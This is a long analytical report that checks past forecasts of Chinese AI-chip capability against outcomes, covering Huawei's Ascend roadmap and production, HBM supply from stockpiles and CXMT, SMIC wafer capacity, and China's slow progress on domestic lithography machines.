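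Chinese accelerators have done worst at training leading models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's CANN software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. CANN could improve quickly, however, because the shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese AI companies a strong reason to find and fix its faults.

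Running finished models is easier than training them. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run models at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, although top Chinese AI companies still train largely on Nvidia chips. So in 2026 the Ascend series was good enough for one of China's best AI companies to order in very large numbers, but it could not replace Nvidia chips in that company's training.

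### Huawei's roadmap to 2029

Huawei published its own forecast in September 2025. According to Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025), the 950PR would come out in early 2026, the 950DT in late 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. The 950PR came out on time. In slides from April 2026, Huawei (2026) still planned to release the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027.

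According to 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, Huawei brought the 960DT forward in September 2026 by three quarters, to early 2027, and the 960PR by one quarter, to the third quarter of 2027. The 970 is still due in 2028, and the 980 should follow in 2029. If Huawei keeps to the new dates, its 2025 forecast will have been nine months too late for the 960DT and three months too late for the 960PR.

The new schedule was less impressive for complete systems. In 2025 Huawei planned a machine with 15,488 of the 960 chips and an 8-bit speed of 30,000 PFLOPS, according to Converge Digest. The 960 machine it presented in 2026 has 4,096 chips and a speed of about 8,000 PFLOPS, the same as the 8,192-chip machine it had planned with the 950. Huawei may still build the larger version by the original date of late 2027.

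Epoch AI, whose analysis uses the older dates, expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei plans to quadruple speed between the 950 and the 970, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise transistor density by only 20%. The remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. That would lower yields, and one faulty connection can ruin an expensive package. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and the chips inside them are denser.

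Epoch AI's forecast could prove too pessimistic about Huawei's chips. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will be twice as fast as expected at 4-bit arithmetic. If the expected figure was the 4 PFLOPS on the 2025 roadmap, the chip would reach 8 PFLOPS in the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI had expected the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024, with a lag of about four years. The 960PR would cut that lag to under three years, but only for 4-bit work and only if Huawei delivers the chip as announced.

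### Many weaker chips instead of a few strong ones

Huawei's main answer to the gap is to connect more chips. Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, said in 2025 that large systems let the company compete with Nvidia despite weaker individual chips, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. The arithmetic is simple:

$$C = N \cdot p \cdot u$$

A cluster's useful computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each and by utilisation, the share of that peak the cluster achieves in practice. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 B300s, each with a 4-bit peak of 13.5 PFLOPS, for a total of 972 PFLOPS. Matching that peak would take 486 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, at 2 PFLOPS each. Huawei's planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950s would have the same peak as almost 17 Nvidia racks.

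Xu's own comparison gives a similar result for individual chips. CGTN (2025) quotes Xu as saying that a cluster of 500,000 Ascend 950s would be 2.5 times the size of xAI's Colossus supercomputer, with 1.3 times the computing power. Each Huawei chip would therefore provide about half as much computing power (1.3 / 2.5 = 0.52) as a chip in Colossus.

Utilisation can change these numbers considerably. Huawei says it has raised utilisation in clusters of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. If the Nvidia rack runs at 40%, Huawei would need 972 chips to match it at 20% utilisation, but better networking and software that raised utilisation to 35% would reduce that to about 555.

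This approach uses more electricity. If each Ascend 950 drew, hypothetically, half as much power as a B300, the 486 chips would use 3.4 times as much as the Nvidia rack. At 20% utilisation, the factor would be 6.8. Larger systems also need more switches and optical links, which add to power use. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its previous generation, so the gap in power use will grow unless Huawei's efficiency improves as quickly.

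Extra chips help more with some tasks than others. Inside Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. An earlier Huawei system could do this with 384 chips, at less than half the speed per chip, but Epoch AI says Huawei's 8,192-chip system cannot. Data travelling between distant chips in the larger system passes through shared links that may be congested. The system therefore suits models that engineers can split into parts that exchange data mostly with neighbouring parts. Huawei has not published measurements of how well it handles other work.

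### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a circuit between two dies and join them face to face through a dense array of tiny copper pads. The transistors stay the same size, but almost twice as many fit in the same area. Some signals also take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the chip, which saves time and power.

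Stacking could also relieve the memory problem. In an ordinary accelerator, data enters and leaves through the edges of the die. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area available for arithmetic but only doubles the perimeter. Memory bonded directly above or below the processor could send data through the whole surface instead.

Huawei is starting with phone chips, and reports that its first folded one, in 2026, has 54% more transistors in the same area and uses 41% less power. An accelerator is much harder to fold. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, so about half of all two-die stacks would have two good dies. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and only 1% to 2% of stacks would have two good dies. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste. Heat is also a problem, since an accelerator draws hundreds of watts,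 while a phone chip draws perhaps 10.

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, with 400 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei presumably counts transistors differently from outside analysts, so this target may not be comparable with their measurements. Its series starts at 155 million for 2025, whereas outside analysts measured about 113 million for N+3.

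Export controls are a smaller obstacle to chip stacking than to lithography. China can still import most of the bonding machines, and YMTC already bonds memory wafers in volume. But Nvidia can stack chips too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman to do so in 2028 on a 1.6 nm-class process, which would give it nearly four times the transistor density of Huawei's Ascend chips at that time.

### Fixed and moving targets

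In 2020, the forecasts "China will match the A100" and "China will match Nvidia's best chip" referred to the same product. By late 2026, only the first had come true. The Ascend 950 scores 8,000 on the US scale of total processing performance, compared with about 5,000 for the A100, but Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 with 4-bit numbers.

Both outcomes are consistent with a lag that never changes. If Nvidia's speed doubles every T years and Huawei follows L years behind, Nvidia's lead in speed is always

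$$R = 2^{L/T}$$

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a constant three-year lag leaves a 4.3-fold gap in speed, and a four-year lag leaves a 7-fold gap. Memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years, so a four-year lag leaves a 2.3-fold gap, close to the ratios in the table. If Huawei stayed four years behind, it would match the performance of any given Nvidia chip four years later but would never catch up with Nvidia's latest chips.

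Huawei plans to double the speed of its AI chips with each yearly generation. If it did so from 2026 onwards and Nvidia kept to its historical trend, Huawei would take about nine years to close the present gap. That estimate is probably optimistic, since Epoch AI expects the gap to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

A third standard for Chinese accelerators is the best foreign chip that Chinese customers can buy. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that US officials expected the October 2022 rules to leave China with Nvidia's V100 from 2017. They did not realise that Nvidia could turn finished A100s into the exportable A800 by blowing fuses on the chips. If the officials had been right, Huawei's 910B might have been the best accelerator on open sale in China in 2023. Since Washington approved sales of the H200, which is from the same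 generation as the H100, Huawei's Ascend chips have had to compete with it wherever Chinese buyers can get it. A forecast that Chinese customers will prefer Chinese accelerators can therefore fail because of a decision in Washington, even if Huawei's chips improve as predicted.

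## The number of AI chips China would make

Connecting many weak chips helps Huawei only if it can get enough of them, so forecasters also estimated how many Ascend accelerators it would produce. Because Huawei does not publish production figures, even the totals for past years are outsiders' estimates.

### The target for 2024

Early in 2024, Chinese media expected Huawei to make 400,000 to 500,000 Ascend 910Bs that year, according to Asia Times' *Low yield for SMIC-Huawei Nvidia knockoff*. SMIC had projected 500,000 a year, but by late June it was far short of that pace. TrendForce relayed a Korean press report that four out of five chips were defective after more than half a year of mass production. Machines also broke down often because US controls had disrupted the supply of spare parts. heise online's *Chinese chips* cites a Reuters report that SMIC could not process enough wafers at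 7 nm, and that SMIC and Huawei had chosen to make fewer phone processors so that they could make more accelerators.

The total predicted for 2024 was about right, even though the evidence above suggests it was too high. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Huawei's shipments for the year at 507,000 chips, mostly 910Bs. Shipments reached the predicted level because TSMC had made many of the dies, which had little to do with SMIC.

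Even that total is uncertain. Nvidia told the US government that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024, according to a report reviewed by The Wire China. Nvidia had collected the figures from think tanks, banks and consultancies and had done no modelling of its own, so the range shows how much outsiders still disagreed after the year had ended.

### From wafers to accelerators

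An estimate of what SMIC can make is a chain of multiplications:

$$N = 12 \cdot W \cdot D \cdot Y \cdot \frac{1}{d} \cdot P$$

N is the number of accelerators made per year, W the number of wafers SMIC devotes to them per month, D the number of dies per wafer, Y the yield, d the number of dies per accelerator, and P the share of accelerators that survive packaging.

CSIS published most of these values in March 2025. Its sources said SMIC was processing 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and expected to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. The 910B's die measures about 666 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. About 20% of those dies were fully functional. The 910C needs two dies, and roughly 75% of assembled 910Cs survived packaging.

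If SMIC used a quarter of its 20,000 wafers a month for the 910C, those 5,000 wafers would hold 400,000 dies, of which 80,000 would work. At two dies each, that is enough for 40,000 accelerators a month. Of these, 30,000 would survive packaging, or 360,000 a year.

The yield is the least reliable number in this chain. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had risen to about 40%, but CSIS's sources said it was still 20%. Both figures may come from the same wafers, since CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources also counted dies that work at reduced performance. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* similarly guessed that 20% of the chips were flawless and that Huawei could use many of the others at lower speeds, although CSIS found little demand for the slower chips.

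A modest difference in defect density would produce the same disagreement. 39% of these large dies would work at a defect density of 0.14, the figure Patel and colleagues had heard in 2023, but only 20% would work at 0.24.

The table repeats the calculation for other values. The 60% column is a hypothetical case in which Huawei also uses many imperfect dies.

| Wafers a month for the 910C | 20% yield | 40% yield | 60% yield |
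|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (a tenth of 20,000) | 144,000 | 288,000 | 432,000 |
| 5,000 (a quarter of 20,000) | 360,000 | 720,000 | 1,080,000 |
| 12,500 (a quarter of 50,000) | 900,000 | 1,800,000 | 2,700,000 |

Yield alone can change the estimate threefold. The number of wafers matters even more, and it depends on how SMIC chooses to divide its capacity among products. Large dies have low yields, so SMIC had good reason to make phone processors instead, and Patel and colleagues believed that it gave Ascend chips a fairly small share of its capacity. If SMIC made 50,000 wafers a month and used them all for the 910C at a 20% yield, it would get 3.6 million chips a year. CSIS considered that unlikely, because Huawei also needs 7 nm chips for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers.

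### 200,000 or 800,000

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, gave Congress a much lower figure, saying Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Colaco quotes him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Kessler also warned lawmakers against a false sense of security, since China was investing heavily.

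Private forecasters mostly expected far more than 200,000. A month earlier, an analyst at Mizuho Securities had predicted shipments of 700,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Nvidia predicted sales of 1 million in a report to the government. In September, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

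Chris McGuire, a former official who had helped design the US chip controls, gave an estimate closer to Kessler's. His *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, used 400,000 as its median case and 800,000 as a "very aggressive" one. People familiar with Huawei's plans had expected 300,000 to 400,000.

The aggressive case turned out to be the most accurate. The market-research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

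| Forecast for 2025 | Date | Ascend chips | IDC's count divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 | 1.2 |
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | At least 4.1 |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1,000,000 | 0.8 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 1.0 |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 2.0 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 1.0 |

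IDC's figure is the closest to a measurement, but it counts shipments rather than production and covers only China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 units in 2025. The three figures are within 2% of each other, but they are probably not independent, because Epoch AI bases parts of its work on SemiAnalysis's estimates. Sources also disagree about which chips Huawei made, which the totals don't show. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg in autumn 2025 that the company would make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half the number Patel and colleagues expected.

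If Kessler meant all the Ascend chips Huawei could deliver, the forecast was too low by a factor of four. But Kessler spoke of production capacity and may have meant only chips with SMIC dies, in which case the error would be much smaller. The American Enterprise Institute reports that most of the 2025 accelerators used TSMC wafers, which leaves fewer than 400,000 with SMIC dies.

The forecasters' interests don't fully explain their disagreement. A low number suited Kessler, who was defending the controls, and a high number suited Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell to China. But Patel and colleagues wanted stricter controls and still gave a number four times as high as Kessler's.

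### Dies from TSMC

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 but regained it through intermediaries. According to Epoch AI, it violated US export controls by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through the Chinese company Sophgo. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies this way. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million.

The dies TSMC supplied were enough to account for almost everything Huawei shipped. The 2025 shipments contained about 1.46 million dies by Patel and colleagues' figures, with two in each 910C and one in each 910B. If nearly all the chips shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, they contained about half a million more. If 25% of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed roughly 2.6 million for both years, fewer than TSMC had supplied.

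SMIC made Ascend dies in those years, so Huawei presumably saved some of the dies from TSMC for later. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to last until about mid-2026. Even so, the calculation means that the shipment totals for 2024 and 2025 are almost no guide to SMIC's output. McGuire suspected that TSMC might have made the vast majority of the 910Bs and 910Cs, or even all of them. The researcher Lennart Heim made the same point to The Wire China, asking why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could have made that many chips in China.

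Forecasters who based their estimates on SMIC's wafers therefore missed most of the supply. Those who counted the dies from TSMC, such as Patel and colleagues, came closest.

### Imported machines

Chinese chipmakers also imported lithography machines faster than the controls on them took effect. China bought 78 from the Netherlands in 2022 and 176 in 2023, according to DIGITIMES, though these numbers include older types. For 2024, the American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese buyers received about 90 immersion DUV machines, or 70% of the 129 that ASML shipped worldwide. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, also found that most of ASML's immersion machines went to China that year.

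These machines could in theory print far more chips than SMIC makes. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that each could perform up to 2.4 million wafer exposures a year. If a 7 nm wafer needs about 80 exposures, 90 machines could handle 2.7 million wafers a year, or 225,000 a month, more than four times SMIC's target of 50,000. No factory runs its machines nonstop, and many of the buyers make older kinds of chips, but even a quarter of this capacity would exceed the target.

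SMIC's bottleneck in 2024 was American equipment for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement, not lithography. CSIS's sources said that it had enough immersion lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below. SMIC got some of the equipment it lacked from inside China. According to CSIS, by early 2025 it had acquired machines that two other Chinese chip companies and Huawei's factory in Dongguan had legally bought, and had moved them to its 7 nm plant. A forecast based only on what SMIC itself could import would have left these machines out.

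The expected jump in capacity is harder to confirm. Patel and colleagues forecast at least 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But Nikkei Asia's figure for all of China in February 2026 was under 20,000. If Nikkei Asia was right, the forecast for the end of 2025 was more than double the true figure. However, the two sources may define "advanced" differently, or one may describe installed machines and the other actual output.

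### The memory stockpile

Huawei's supply of HBM followed a similar pattern. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the US planned to restrict HBM sales to China, but the government did not announce the rule until 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues calculate that China acquired 13 million stacks in all, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung delivered 7 million stacks, more than half of China's total, between the announcement and the deadline.

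A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and believed that a shortage of HBM was already limiting production. They thought Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year with unlimited HBM, instead of 805,000.

Epoch AI's model fits poorly with a memory shortage. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and estimates that the company had enough left at the start of 2026 for at least 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei might have been saving memory for later, but if it had that much left, it was not yet short in the ordinary sense. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how many memory stacks Huawei holds.

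Smuggling is even harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated it from the monthly revenues of two Samsung memory distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM to China. It treated unusually high sales as smuggled HBM and converted them into gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

### Forecasts for CXMT

Once the foreign HBM stacks run out, Huawei depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, which had shipped very little HBM by September 2025. That month, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. They concluded that without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025.

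The forecast for CXMT seems to have been about right. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes. The earlier forecast amounts to 32 to 38 million gigabytes for all Chinese customers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets about three-quarters of CXMT's output, which would be about 24 to 29 million gigabytes of the forecast total. But Epoch AI takes the number of wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is weak evidence, and there is still no count of the stacks CXMT has made.

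Huawei's products offer some independent evidence. The company scheduled the 950DT, which needs HBM, well after the 950PR, which appears not to use it. Epoch AI thinks the 950DT's 96-gigabyte version uses stacks of 8 memory dies because CXMT probably can't yet mass-produce stacks of 12. Patel and colleagues also thought CXMT could probably make HBM3E in 2026. That looks too optimistic, since Epoch AI places Chinese HBM two generations behind the best.

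SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that level in December 2026 and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. These two assumptions about timing cut Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by three quarters.

It is too early to judge the forecasts for later years. SemiAnalysis expects 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. From those figures, Epoch AI estimates that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce chips in 2028 with about as much computing power as 1 million H100s, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. A rough, deliberately optimistic calculation for 2030 gives the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s.

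### Output in 2026

The predicted fall in Ascend production does not appear to have happened. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million units, nearly double the 2025 figure, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship that many. Both numbers are projections because there is no count for the year yet, and the estimate for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

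Patel and colleagues considered whether China would use slower memory, but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei used such memory in the 950PR, a chip built for prefill that makes up half of the estimated 1.5 million units. The forecast was roughly right about the shortage but underestimated how far Huawei could design around it.

The US government's expectations had risen by the time it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, six months after Kessler's testimony. A letter to the Commerce Secretary from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites a press report that the decision was based partly on estimates that 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Epoch AI expects 430,000. CSIS's arithmetic gives roughly the higher number if SMIC uses all its 7 nm wafers for the 910C and memory is unlimited. The estimate may therefore have been fair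 for the number of dies SMIC could print, but it was too high for the number of accelerators Huawei could finish.

Confusing dies with chips can cause similar errors. Bloomberg reported in autumn 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That number is close to the 1.5 million units in later estimates, but those units need about 3 million dies because each has two processor dies.

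Huawei says it cannot meet demand for its AI chips, as Peddie (2026) reported in September in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The company is also limiting deliveries abroad, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026). Two weeks later, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia still shipped 2.2 million accelerators there in 2025, by IDC's count. If Xu is right, much of the change may be due to Beijing, which has kept Nvidia out of the market even though Washington has cleared the H200.

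It is less clear what limits Huawei now. Epoch AI says it is HBM. Patel and colleagues had likewise predicted that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 Liang and Li described 15 chip companies competing for its scarce 7 nm capacity. A rough calculation suggests that both accounts can be right. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, whose dies are small enough that about 140 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 57% and the same packaging losses as before, Huawei would need 3,000 wafers a month for them, a small part of any estimate of SMIC's capacity. At a yield of 20% it would need 8,500, a large share of that capacity if the total is below 20,000. CSIS reports that Huawei has more influence over SMIC than any other customer does, so Huawei may get the wafers it needs and run short of memory, while its rivals cannot get enough wafers.

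### How much of it China made itself

Huawei's Ascend chips of 2025 were designed in China but made largely from foreign parts. Most contained dies from TSMC, and nearly all must have used foreign HBM, because China's CXMT had barely begun to make any.

The table divides Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by source of memory. The table gives computing power in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. An Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.79.

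| Memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 39% |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |

At most 57% of the computing power Huawei adds in 2026 therefore comes from chips with Chinese memory, and only 14% from chips with Chinese HBM. That is still a large change from the year before. SMIC makes the processors for all the 950s, while many of the remaining 910Cs may contain the last of TSMC's dies.

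The table also shows why counting units exaggerates growth. If Patel and colleagues had the 2025 mix right, that year's Ascends were equivalent to about 580,000 H100s. The total for 2026 is 880,000, about 50% more, although the number of units almost doubles. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Other Chinese companies add to the national total, though most forecasts ignored them. IDC counted 1.65 million accelerators from all Chinese vendors in 2025, about twice Huawei's number. Alibaba's chip unit accounted for 265,000 of them. It is unclear how many were made in Chinese factories. CSIS expected a US rule of January 2025 to stop Chinese designers from using TSMC to make AI chips above the export-control thresholds. But one source told The Straits Times that some had kept access to TSMC's 7 nm technology until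 November 2026.

Even the chips SMIC makes depend on foreign suppliers. ASML had installed about 1,400 lithography and measurement machines in China by November 2023, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese industry planned to build only about five immersion DUV machines of its own in 2026.

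## Domestic lithography machines

SMIC prints all its advanced chips on machines from ASML, which need foreign servicing and spare parts for as long as they run. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC and four other Chinese companies, as well as servicing of the machines they already own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China can end this dependence only by building its own lithography machines, which has been the hardest part of producing chips without foreign tools.

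### Targets from Beijing

In 2015, before the controls began, Beijing launched Made in China 2025, a strategy for producing more high-technology goods at home. The State Strategic Advisory Committee's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015) called for mass production at 16/14 nm by 2020. Chips made in China were to meet 49% of the country's demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030. Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes, and later half of the equipment for 20–14 nm. For lithography, the roadmap listed 90 nm machines, then immersion machines, then EUV machines. Allen dates the immersion goal to 2025 and the EUV goal to 2030.

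A 2017 revision raised the demand targets to 58% and 80%. In *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap*, Kim and VerWey (2019) were "highly skeptical" and doubted even the revision's claim that local output had met 33% of demand in 2016. A research firm estimated the share at 15.3% in 2018, and foreign companies such as Samsung owned most of the factories.

China met its 14 nm target on time when SMIC reached that process in 2019, but SMIC used foreign machines. Progress on equipment was slower. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese toolmakers won 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025. That beat a government target of 30% but was well below the roadmap's 50%, though the roadmap's figure may cover different equipment.

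The government has also pushed back its deadline for a domestic supply chain, first to 2030 and then to 2040, according to Tom's Hardware. In March 2026, 13 Chinese chip executives set a target of 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). The 2017 roadmap had the same percentage and year.

### SMEE's 28 nm machine

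For two decades China relied mainly on Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, to develop its lithography machines. In June 2020, *First China-made 28nm lithography machine expected to be delivered in 2021-2022* (Zhang, 2020) relayed media reports that SMEE had announced when it would deliver the country's first immersion machine. *Chinese firm to deliver 28nm chip manufacturing machine in 2021-2022* (Global Times, 2020) gave the same dates, citing industry websites.

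The label "28 nm" refers to the process that such a machine can handle with a single exposure per layer. With multipatterning, the same machine might help make 7 nm chips if it aligns successive exposures accurately enough, so SMEE's promise also mattered for AI chips.

Tom's Hardware's *China's 28nm-Capable Chip Fabbing Tool on Track Amid Trade War* reported that SMEE's 28nm lithography machine, with Chinese and Japanese parts, was on track for the fourth quarter of 2021. SMEE missed that date, and in 2023 Tech Wire Asia's *China is anticipating its first 28nm lithography machine* gave a new one, the end of that year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough*, a state-backed shareholder announced the machine that December, but the post soon disappeared. TechInsights reports that comments about the machine also vanished from the messaging service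 WeChat. No factory has put the machine into use.

SMEE's actual sales have been modest, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI. The only machines SMEE has sold steadily are i-line models, an old type that uses 365 nm light. A KrF model, which uses 248 nm light, earned about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. Its 90 nm machine, which uses 193 nm light without water between the lens and the wafer, dates from 2011 and has had negligible sales.

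In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for another KrF machine. The machine's specified alignment error was 15 nm, compared with 2.5 nm for ASML's best immersion models. KrF technology is two generations older than immersion, and this was still SMEE's best-documented order three years after the promised immersion machine was due.

Chinese lithography machines lagged partly because toolmakers improve their machines by watching them process real wafers, and Chinese factories preferred ASML's. A Chinese executive, speaking of domestic machines, told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Export controls weaken the preference for ASML by making foreign machines harder to get.

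Promises like SMEE's also warrant skepticism because the companies making them stand to benefit. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that Chinese companies, universities and local governments have strong reasons to exaggerate because they compete for Beijing's money and recognition.

### What outside experts expected

After the Mate 60 Pro appeared in 2023, the South China Morning Post asked analysts how soon China could replace ASML. Jan-Peter Kleinhans of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung blamed SMEE's slow progress on its suppliers. He said they would need to make "hundreds, thousands of breakthroughs" at about the same time for China to have a domestic immersion machine. Triolo thought China would need at least four to five years to build anything close to a commercial EUV machine using only Chinese suppliers.

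Kleinhans gave no date. Triolo gave only an earliest date, so his forecast would be wrong only if China had such an EUV machine before late 2027. Chinese insiders were hardly more optimistic. Li Jinxiang, an official at China's equipment industry association, said in August 2023 that no chip production line in the country used a Chinese lithography machine.

ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind (Shilov, *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*). In April 2025 the company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. The 2025 remark is too vague to score, but one can check the 2024 estimate of the lag by finding which older ASML machine the best Chinese one resembles.

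The Financial Times likened a machine that SMIC was testing in 2025 to ASML's NXT:1950i. Tom's Hardware dates that model to 2008, which implies a lag of 17 years. The AI Futures Project matches the SMIC machine to ASML's 2007 technology, a lag of 18 years, and analysts at the Swiss bank UBS put China in 2026 at about ASML's 2004 level, a lag of about 22 years. All three lags are longer than 15 years, so ASML's chief executive probably rated China too highly if he was talking about lithography machines rather than chipmaking in general.

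### Why etching advanced and lithography did not

Chinese toolmakers did much better outside lithography. CSET compared world market shares in 2019 and 2024. China's share rose from under 3% to almost 9% in machines for etching and cleaning wafers, and from 2% to 7% in deposition machines, which coat wafers with thin films. It gained eight percentage points in machines that polish wafers flat. It gained almost nothing in lithography, and SMEE held just 4% of the market even for i-line machines.

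Chinese toolmakers have a larger share of China's purchases than of the world market, but their share is still lower in lithography than in etching and deposition. Tom's Hardware puts their share of China's 2025 purchases at more than 40% for etching and deposition and 18% for lithography. Most of the lithography machines were for old processes or for packaging finished chips. CSET counts packaging machines separately, which may explain part of the difference between its figure and the 18%.

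Market shares lag progress, since a machine may spend years in testing before it earns any revenue. They also leave out machines that a company builds for itself, which could matter in Huawei's case. Even so, CSET's data show that a single forecast for "Chinese chip equipment" would have been misleading, because anyone extrapolating from etching would have greatly overestimated progress in lithography.

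The difference also affects what government pressure can achieve. Tom's Hardware reports that since late 2025 new factories have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies. *Innovation under Pressure* (Triolo, American Affairs, 2026) describes this requirement as unwritten guidance, aimed mainly at older processes and applied flexibly where no suitable Chinese machine exists. A factory could meet it with Chinese etching, cleaning and deposition machines and still print every layer with ASML machines.

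### The first immersion machines

The first Chinese immersion machine known to have reached a major chipmaker came from Yuliangsheng, a company founded in 2022 that belongs to the network of firms around Huawei. SMIC received the machine in the summer of 2025, and the Financial Times reported in September that SMIC was testing it. Yuliangsheng hoped to start mass production as early as 2027.

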